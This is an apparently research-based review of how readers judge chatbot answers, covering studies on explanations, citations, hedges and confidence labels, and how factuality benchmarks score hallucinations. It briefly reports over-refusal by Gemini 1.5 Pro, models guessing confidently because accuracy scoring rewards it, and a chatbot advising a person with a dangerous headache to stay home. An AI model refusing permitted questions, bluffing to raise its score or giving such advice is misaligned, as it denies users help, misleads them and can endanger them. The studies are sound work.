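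Readers who know little about a subject may judge claims about it better if they know how false claims tend to persuade. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught some of their 749 American participants common persuasive strategies, such as appeals to fear, and reminded them that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. Participants then rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. The briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on topics participants described as unfamiliar, but by only 0.04 points on familiar ones. Averaged over all claims, the gain was not statistically significant. The false claims came from a language model that the researchers had told to write misinformation. An ordinary chatbot error about the causes of acidosis doesn't appeal to fear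 or hint at a conspiracy, so the briefing may not help readers much in spotting it.

None of these studies directly tested the effect of intermediate knowledge by giving the same answers to people at several measured levels of knowledge and recording both the errors they caught and the right answers they rejected. Such a study would need to test participants' knowledge of the subject beforehand, because people's ratings of their own expertise are a poor substitute. It should include errors that contradict common knowledge, which partial knowledge may help people catch, and true statements that answer the wrong question, which partial knowledge may make people more likely to misjudge. It should also let participants look up any answer for a small fee or after a short wait. People with partial knowledge might catch more errors than novices but look up so many fewer answers that they end up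 with more false beliefs. This false assurance would not show up in a study that only asked participants to accept or reject each answer.

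## Which features of an answer help readers tell right from wrong

Readers who can't judge the content of an answer can still see whether it includes an explanation, sources, contradictions, hedges, or a statement of the model's confidence. Each of these features can make readers more or less willing to accept an answer, but a change in willingness alone doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

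### One test for every feature

A feature helps people tell right answers from wrong ones if the gap between the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept is wider with the feature than without it. If the feature moves both shares equally, it only makes people more trusting or more suspicious. For simple accept-or-reject decisions, the AUC equals 0.5 plus half the gap.

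The table uses invented acceptance rates. A decision is correct if the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Correct decisions, model right 50% of the time | Correct decisions, model right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | 80% | 60% | 20 | 60% | 72% |
| Warning on every answer | 60% | 40% | 20 | 60% | 60% |
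| Warning mostly on wrong answers | 75% | 40% | 35 | 68% | 72% |
| More persuasive style | 90% | 70% | 20 | 60% | 78% |

A warning on every answer cuts overreliance from 60% to 40%, but people also reject more right answers. As a result, the warning doesn't improve their decisions when the model is right half the time, and makes them worse when it is right 80% of the time. A selective warning, shown on only some answers, lowers acceptance of right answers by only five points. It still doesn't improve decisions with the more accurate model, because that model gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

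With the more accurate model, the persuasive style raises correct decisions to 78% but doesn't help anyone spot errors. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct 80% of the time. When a model is usually right, readers can therefore score well by accepting answers uncritically, so researchers should report the gap alongside the share of correct decisions. It is usually better for readers to check an answer with a suspicious feature than to reject it, because a check takes a few minutes and a rejection could lose a right answer.

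### Explanations

An explanation could help readers by exposing a bad argument, but it could also reassure them simply by being there. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a small study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

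Participants' comments suggested that explanations, sources and inconsistencies influenced them. The researchers registered an analysis plan, then tested these features in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight two-option questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Participants could open its links but not search for themselves, and nobody told them which answers were right.

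| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 51.5% |

When answers had neither feature, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible.

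In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5. The two increases did not differ significantly, so the explanations may simply have made people more trusting. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations also discouraged further questions. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% when there was an explanation.

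Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited high-school graduates who had studied science and mathematics but would struggle to solve problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw the reasoning trace, which is the text DeepSeek R1 generated before its answer. Another saw a summary of the trace. Two more saw explanations written after the answer. One of these groups saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

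| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

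Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so the gap between the two was the same as with two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell the difference, but their figures don't support so sharp a contrast. False trust, their term for the share of wrong answers among those people accepted, was highest in the group that saw no explanation. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, false trust was lowest with traces (43.9%), followed by two-sided arguments (45.9%), and highest with the bare answer (54.3%).

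None of these differences is reliable, because each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. With so few, two groups could easily differ by ten points by chance. The main text gives no significance tests. Two-sided arguments are promising mainly because readers who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and because a reader can ask any chatbot for them.

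The explanations in this study may have helped more than those in Theta's answers because a reader with some training can follow the steps of a worked problem, while an explanation of an unfamiliar fact mostly adds more unfamiliar facts. Even with worked problems, participants judged answers less accurately when they found a trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful.

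### Cited sources

A source gives readers something to compare with the answer, so it can help even people who know nothing about the subject. In the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, one question was about grains of rice that double on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then found the mistake by checking the sources.

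In the main experiment, adding sources to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, so sources helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources seemed to help less when the answer also had an explanation, widening the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers by about 8 points instead of 16, but that difference could be due to chance.

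Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and participants clicked on one for only 26% of the answers that had any. When the model's answer was wrong, those who clicked chose the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't click and about 20% for answers without sources. Clicking was voluntary, so part of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

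All of Theta's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Other experiments have tested answers with worse sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants got relevant citations, and others got random ones taken from answers to other people's questions.

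Citations raised participants' trust in answers, and the researchers report that even random citations did so. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but they saw each citation only as a number until they moved the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. Random and relevant citations look the same until checked, so any effect of relevance must have come from these few checks. When participants checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

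Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found much the same in a far larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants rated AI-generated search results on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Broken or invented references raised trust about as much as valid ones. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics.

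Neither experiment compared how often readers accepted right and wrong answers, so neither shows whether citations help readers tell them apart. But both show that readers trust an answer more when it has a citation, whether or not the citation supports it. A citation helps readers who open it and find the relevant fact, but it misleads those who treat its presence as proof.

Checking other sources doesn't guarantee a better result. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded their visits. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the answer they were given. Visits to other AI tools predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web searches did not. Participants chose how to check, so this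 doesn't show that asking a second chatbot works better than searching. Two chatbots can also make the same error.

### Visible inconsistencies

Readers can spot some contradictions without knowing the subject. An answer from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but it gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader could divide the two figures, get about half, and reject the claim.

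Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, 83.3% when it did not, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the increase in acceptance that came with an explanation.

The researchers didn't add or remove the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the effect on right answers is untested. Readers might well accept a right answer less often too if it contradicted itself through a careless slip in one detail.

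A consistent answer is only slightly more reliable than average. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, a quarter of its wrong answers contain a contradiction, and none of its right ones do. A contradiction then proves the answer wrong, but an answer without one still has a 16% chance of being wrong, down from 20%.

### Hedged wording

A phrase such as "I'm not sure" can pass on a model's doubts. It helps only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong and the reader responds to the hedge. If readers go by nothing else, the gap in acceptance is the product of the two:

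gap = (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) × (acceptance of unhedged answers − acceptance of hedged answers)

Suppose a model hedges 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and readers accept 80% of unhedged answers and 40% of hedged ones. Readers would then accept 76% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones, a gap of 8 points. If the model hedged 30% of both, readers would accept 68% of both, so the hedges would make them reject more answers without helping them tell right from wrong.

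In the same example, a model that is right 80% of the time is wrong in 43% of its hedged answers and 16% of its unhedged ones. A hedge is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

Real models' hedges may be less informative than this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews work which found that models rarely hedge, because they tend to sound helpful and decisive, and that they choose their hedges inconsistently. It also describes a 2023 study in which the confidence models stated in their explanations averaged 94%, whatever the quality of the explanation. The models in that study are now several generations old, but more recent tests have also found models far too confident in their wrong answers.

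How readers interpret an expression of uncertainty also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises experiments in which people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event was common than when it was rare. For equally common events, they read it as a higher probability when the consequences were severe. A patient might therefore take "possibly" to mean a greater chance for a dangerous side effect than for a mild one, even if the model uses the word for the same probability both times.

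There is less direct evidence on whether hedges help people judge answers. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park), a pilot study with six participants, independently varied whether an answer included the phrase "I'm not sure" and whether its citation was relevant. People opened the source in 70% of the trials with the hedge and 30% of those without it. A hedge that leads people to open the source could be very useful. But the paper's figures for how often people adopted answers are hard to believe. They imply that when people didn't open the source, they adopted nearly every answer with an irrelevant citation but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, although they couldn't have seen the difference. The paper also doesn't report adoption separately for right and wrong answers.

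Yazan and colleagues describe a larger experiment from 2024 on medical questions, in which the AI expressed uncertainty and participants could consult other sources. Searching the web made people less likely to agree blindly with the AI and more accurate, but they still did worse overall than people without AI. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that wording matched to a model's internal confidence would help more.

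Colour can signal uncertainty, as hedging words do. In Li and Aral's experiment, some participants saw orange highlighting on text in which the model had low confidence, and others also saw green highlighting on high-confidence text. Both versions lowered trust compared with no highlighting. Li and Aral conclude that showing confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low, but nobody saw green alone, so the orange highlighting may explain the whole effect. The experiment also recorded willingness to share, clicks and time spent, but it didn't compare people's responses to right and wrong answers. The highlighting may therefore have helped people doubt inaccurate passages or made them doubt everything.

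### Stated confidence

A confidence level is a more explicit version of the same signal. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, tested what happens when the confidence level is misleading. In it, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, saw advice from a simulated AI and could then revise their answers. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had been right about 26% of the time.

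The advice came labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The label matched the answer's correctness on eight of the 20 puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and moderate on the other five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the label matched and by 2 points when it was misleading.

People relied more on the AI's confidence rating than on their own judgment of the advice. When participants started with a wrong answer and received right advice, the ratio of answers kept to answers corrected was 0.53 if the AI was highly confident and 5.96 if it was only slightly confident, so most people ignored right advice that had a low confidence rating. Participants who started with a right answer were also more likely to give it up after wrong advice if that advice had a high rating rather than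 a low one.

On the eight puzzles with helpful labels, high confidence always meant the answer was right and low confidence always meant it was wrong. Fregosi and colleagues call these labels "calibrated", but a well-calibrated system is still wrong one time in ten when it is 90% confident. The 20-point gain is therefore an optimistic estimate of what real confidence labels could achieve. The puzzles also differed between conditions and came in a fixed order, so difficulty or practice may explain part of the result.

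Numerical confidence scores are less ambiguous than words, but people don't agree on what counts as a high score. Fregosi and colleagues note that some studies have treated 75% as high and others as medium. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which people trusted an AI more when its score was above 80% and less when it was below 60%. According to Palod and colleagues, the scores in that experiment helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were similar.

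A chatbot's stated confidence is useful only if it has tracked the chatbot's accuracy on similar questions, so a reader who doesn't know that record shouldn't take "95% sure" at face value.

### The order in which to use them

These results suggest an order in which a reader without subject knowledge could check an answer, starting with the warning signs that take the least effort to spot. Researchers have tested some of these steps, but not the whole sequence.

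1. **Ignore how good the answer sounds.** Length and the presence of citations raise trust without showing that an answer is right. Friendliness is no better: Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style.
2. **Look for contradictions.** Compare the conclusion with the details, and do any simple arithmetic. A contradiction is a strong reason to check, but a consistent answer has earned little extra trust.
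3. **Notice hedges and low confidence.** Treat them as reasons to check. Don't treat a confident tone as a reason to skip checking.
4. **Open the source for the claim that matters most.** Make sure that it exists, concerns the same question and says what the answer claims. If the answer cites nothing, search for a source that doesn't depend on the chatbot. This step has the best experimental support, and it is the one most people skip.
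5. **Ask for the best case on each side.** If the source doesn't settle the matter, ask the model to argue for and against its answer. Then check the facts on which the two sides disagree, because the model can invent evidence for either.
6. **Ask someone who knows the subject.** Do this before acting if the answer is still in doubt and a mistake would be costly.

The first three steps take a minute or two and are enough when an error would do no harm. If an error could do serious harm, readers should also check the source, even if they found nothing suspicious in the first three steps, because most wrong answers may contain neither a contradiction nor a hedge.

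## What current factuality benchmarks count

Readers who can't spot a model's errors can look up its score on a factuality benchmark, but the same model can score very differently on two of them. Five questions explain most of the differences:

1. Which prompts does the model receive, and did the designers pick them because models fail on them?
2. Does the score count whole answers or single claims?
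3. Who or what decides whether a statement is true, and with what evidence?
4. What happens when the model abstains, by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know?
5. Do all errors count equally when the designers add them up?

A benchmark score can change greatly with the unit used to mark errors. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reviewed benchmarks for hallucination detectors, programs that flag false statements in a model's text. In one example, the same detector output scored from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marked errors by character, word, named entity or sentence.

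### Short questions with one answer

SimpleQA, a benchmark from 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that a grader can check. One asks when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Each reply is right, wrong or an abstention, and the usual headline figure is accuracy:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

Accuracy treats an abstention as no better than a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mainly OpenAI researchers, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. A model that guesses when it is unsure sometimes earns a point it would not get by abstaining. Developers choose and tune models by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth,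 WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and it may rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature*. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

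An invented example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Two models get the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, and Model B abstains on 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 50 | 15 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 50% | 15% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 50% | 25% |
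| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 27% |

Any of the last three figures could be called a "hallucination rate", so a reader comparing two such rates should check the denominators first. For someone who can't tell which answers are wrong, the most useful figure is the share of attempted questions answered wrongly, because it gives the chance that an answer they see is false.

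### What a wrong answer should cost

A benchmark can remove the reward for guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers:

score = (right answers − *L* × wrong answers) / all questions

Here *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer, and an abstention counts as zero. Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), and stating both in the prompt. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

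*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table gives the two invented models' scores at four thresholds, in points per 100 questions, assuming neither model changes its behaviour.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Model A | Model B | A model that always abstains |
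|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −400 | −90 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

Model B scores higher than Model A when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a seventh of a point. If the two models gave the same answers to the 60 questions that both attempted, five of Model A's 40 extra answers were right and 35 were wrong. At a threshold of 90%, both models score lower than one that never answers, because even Model B is right on only 75% of the questions it attempts.

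The right penalty depends on the user. If a wrong answer wastes five times as much time as a right one saves, the penalty should be 5. Kalai and colleagues (2025) accept that the ideal penalty might reflect likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They prefer to set somewhat arbitrary thresholds and tell the model what they are. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do in exams that deduct marks.

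Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing errors. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks models for three facts about a person or thing and awards one point for each correct fact, or one point for abstaining. A model should therefore answer only if it expects to get more than one fact right.

The *Nature* paper also tests whether scoring by accuracy discourages developers from reducing hallucinations. The researchers had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who adopted the method would fall in an accuracy ranking. The method can't catch an error that a model repeats, as GPT-5.1 did on some of the mechanics problems Deutsch and Oca gave it.

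OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that rising accuracy will not eliminate errors, because some real questions have no available answer, however capable the model is. A model can avoid error on those questions only by abstaining.

### Recent scores with a penalty

The company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. It tests models on difficult factual questions and penalizes wrong answers. Its index runs from −100 to 100 and is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, followed by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8.

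On 24 April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" setting, as the most accurate model, with 57% of answers right. At most 43% were wrong, so its index (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was at least 14, higher than the leading score the previous November. Gemini 3 Pro got 56% right. If it was about as accurate in November, when its index was 13, it got about 43% of the questions wrong then and hardly ever abstained.

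The lowest hallucination rate in April was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. By 18 June, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. Judging by its name, this model has only about a billion parameters, so it is unlikely to know the answers to many difficult questions and probably reached 1% by abstaining on nearly everything. Neither a low hallucination rate nor high accuracy is enough alone, so someone choosing a model for factual questions should look at both, or at the index with a penalty that suits the task.

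These figures are several months old, and Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, which reports a "Net Score". Comparing scores across the two versions may be misleading.

### Long answers split into claims

People also ask chatbots for explanations, advice and biographies, and a long answer is rarely all true or all false. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, describe how most benchmarks for such answers work. A language model splits the answer into short statements, compares each with a trusted source, and counts the ones that the source supports. The best-known early example is FActScore (2023), which its designers developed on biographies. Its basic measure is claim precision:

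claim precision = supported claims / all claims checked

An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 90%. If the model had given only the five claims it was surest of, it might have scored 100%, so precision rewards short, safe answers. A refusal contains no claims, so its precision is undefined and the designers need a separate rule for it. SAFE (2024) later added a measure of recall, which gives full marks only to answers with at least a set number of supported facts. VeriScore (2024) checks only verifiable claims, so opinions and advice don't count.

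Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *FactBench* from prompts that people had really used. They started with 294,333 distinct prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and used a program to group them by topic. They then dropped prompts whose answers nobody could verify and scored the rest for clarity and general interest. From those that passed, they chose 1,000 on which models had produced the most false or doubtful statements.

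The resulting benchmark tests known weaknesses well but gives a poor estimate of how often models err in ordinary use, where most prompts are easier. It also leaves out many obscure subjects, on which undetected errors are probably most common. The grouping program treated 48.5% of the prompts as outliers, and the researchers excluded these to remove niche requests.

To score an answer, a language model, Llama 3 70B, extracts its factual claims, searches Google for evidence over several rounds, and labels each claim supported, unsupported or undecidable. The last label covers claims that the evidence doesn't settle. The hallucination score is:

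*H* = (unsupported claims + ½ × undecidable claims) / √(all verifiable claims)

The square root makes a long answer score worse than a short one with the same share of errors. An answer with 16 verifiable claims, of which two are unsupported and two are undecidable, scores (2 + 1)/4, or 0.75. An answer four times as long with the same proportions scores (8 + 4)/8, or 1.5, although claim precision is 75% for both. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose this formula so that many true statements couldn't hide the false ones. A reader who believes every claim would come away from the longer answer with four times as many false beliefs.

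How a benchmark treats undecidable claims can change the ranking of models. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did no better than the version with 70 billion, and sometimes worse. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's more subjective statements, which led to more undecidable claims. Refusals can also affect the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused significantly more often than the other models, and the researchers report "over-refusal in 25% of cases".

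Automatic judges also make mistakes. FactBench's labels agreed with human judgments better than earlier methods did, in a comparison on 4,467 statements, each annotated by two people. In KGHaluBench, one automatic filter checks whether the answer describes the right person or thing, and it agreed with people 79% of the time. Another checks the individual facts and agreed 88% of the time. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore be due more to the judge's errors than to the models.

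### Errors in the part that matters

Claim precision weighs a false answer to the user's question the same as a false aside. Wanner and colleagues built a dataset, VITALERRORS, to find out how much this matters. They collected a model's answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model make two versions of each with as few changes as possible, one that left out the most important fact and one that got it wrong. In an answer about Geronimo's tribe, for example, the first version dropped the sentence that named the Apache, and the second replaced "Apache" with "Sioux".

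They then scored all three versions with FActScore and with their own measures, which count only the claims that GPT-4o classified as "vital". The table gives the results for questions with a single right answer.

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim precision (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision of vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
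| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

A wrong key fact lowered claim precision by only 6 points. Answers averaged about 22 claims, so one false claim would be expected to lower precision by about 4.5 points. Only four or five claims per answer were vital, so the same error lowered the precision of vital claims by 24 points.

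Recall detected the missing fact, but no version of precision did, because precision measures only the accuracy of what an answer includes. A benchmark that measures only precision would have passed the chatbot that told a user with a life-threatening headache to take aspirin and stay home, as long as each of its statements was true.

The vital measures also flagged an unsupported vital claim in 45% of the original answers, so a flag is weak evidence that an answer was altered. They work less well for open-ended requests, such as biographies, where a wrong key fact lowered the precision of vital claims by only 7 points. It is unclear whether someone's birthplace matters more than their occupation, and GPT-4o labelled many more claims as vital for these requests.

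Wanner and colleagues argue that their weighting fits users' perceptions, because mistakes in vital information undermine trust more than mistakes in minor details. They did not test this with users, and a mistake can undermine trust only if the user notices it. An important error may be easy to notice. For example, the altered answer on Geronimo calls him a Sioux and then places him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache, so a careful reader could spot the contradiction without knowing anything about him. Wanner and colleagues leave open how much more a vital error should count than a minor one, and suggest that the answer would have to come from users' preferences.

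### Errors stated with caution

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 questions in Arabic. Human annotators marked the answers and counted a wrong one as a hallucination only if the model presented it as fact. If the model expressed doubt, they recorded an ordinary error, which didn't add to the hallucination rate. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucinations, 25%, and Noon, an Arabic model, had the highest, 85%.

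These rates come from deliberately hard questions. Alansari and Luqman first tested the same 17 models on 1,153 questions and kept the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote another 500 that targeted the weaknesses they had seen.

It makes sense to treat hedged errors more leniently, because a hedge gives the reader a reason to check. But HalluScore doesn't count these errors at all, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by hedging every answer, which wouldn't help readers. A fair score would also have to count how often the model hedges when it is right.

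The headline rate also leaves out false details attached to a right answer. Alansari and Luqman count these separately and report them as 0.03% for Claude Opus and 0.01% for GPT-5. These figures must be proportions, meaning 3% and 1%, because 0.03% of 827 answers would be about a quarter of one answer. Claude's answers were three times as long as GPT-5's, so it had more chances to include such details. Readers who know the main answer is right may be especially likely to believe the rest.

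Researchers disagree about whether an error expressed with uncertainty is a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) audited text-related papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The audit also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The audit would have missed work such as FActScore, whose title doesn't contain "hallucination".

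Kim and colleagues treat plausibility as confidence, and count any answer that doesn't openly express doubt as confident. They argue that current models write so fluently that nearly everything they produce is plausible on the surface, and that a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. The second reason is sound, but the first concerns only style. Two errors in equally fluent and confident sentences can differ greatly in believability. Most adults would reject the claim that Paris is in Italy, but few would question a wrong date for a minor treaty. *Plausibility as Failure* found that people recognised errors less well as answers became more plausible, which would make no sense if all fluent answers were equally plausible.

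The audit's labels also don't always describe what a user saw. Kim and colleagues ask a model the same question in many ways. If it never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they classify the case as uncertainty, even if a user who asked only the original question would have received a confident wrong answer.

Their distinction between two kinds of hallucination is more useful to readers. A "confabulation" is an error that no rewording of the question corrects. A "semantic illusion" is one that some rewording does correct, so a reader who asks again in different words may get the right answer.

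### Existing weights and human detection

Benchmarks therefore already count some errors for more than others, but for different reasons.

| Benchmark or measure | What changes the weight | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Whether the model answered wrongly or abstained | The designers, through the penalty |
| Vital measures on VITALERRORS | How much a claim matters to the question | GPT-4o |
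| FactBench | Whether web evidence settles a claim | Llama 3 70B, with a half weight set by the designers |
| HalluScore | Whether the model expressed doubt | Human annotators |
| KGHaluBench | How obscure and difficult the question is | Popularity statistics and models' earlier results |

KGHaluBench comes closest to measuring what readers are likely to know, because its popularity statistics include page views. But Robertson and colleagues use difficulty to make scores on different sets of questions comparable, so the same accuracy earns a higher score on a harder set. This penalizes errors on obscure subjects less, whereas detectability weighting would probably penalize them more because readers are less likely to notice them.

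None of the benchmarks in the table weights errors by how often people detect them. Some use human judges, but the judges have the correct answer or a search engine, so their judgments show whether a statement is true, not whether an unaided reader would have noticed that it was false. Belikova and Rykov classify benchmarks by the origin of the errors, their type and the unit of text, but not by human detection. The literature is large and growing fast, so someone may have published a benchmark that weights errors by detection.

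## Building a score that weights errors by how hard they are to detect

To weight errors by detectability, a researcher has to find out how often readers notice each one. This takes five steps:

1. Test readers' knowledge of the subject and group them by the result.
2. Collect false claims that models have really made, and mix them with true ones.
3. Have the readers accept or reject each claim without looking anything up.
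4. For each group, estimate the detection rate (the share of false claims that readers reject) and the false-alarm rate (the share of true claims that they reject).
5. Weight each error by the chance that readers miss it, and add up the weights.

### Choosing readers and claims

The knowledge test should cover the same subject as the claims but not the same facts, because a question about a fact would make readers wary of the claim when it appears. The test should also be fairly long. For someone who knows 60% of a subject, the standard error of the score is about 15 percentage points on a ten-question test and 9 points on a 30-question test. A short test puts many people in the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

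The errors should come from real answers. Belikova and Rykov distinguish among errors that arise naturally in a model's output, errors that researchers provoke, and errors that researchers construct. Constructed errors take little effort to produce, but they may be easier or harder to spot than the ones readers meet. The altered answer about Geronimo, for example, contradicted itself because its designers had changed only one word.

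To find natural errors, an expert has to check a random sample of a model's claims. If 6% are false, finding 60 errors means checking about 1,000 claims. Checking only the claims in which the model reports low confidence leaves out many confident errors, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They divide answers into levels of confidence, sample at random within each level, and weight the results by each level's share of all answers. In a simulation with 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when levels with more answers got more checks, and 4.6 points when every level got the same number.

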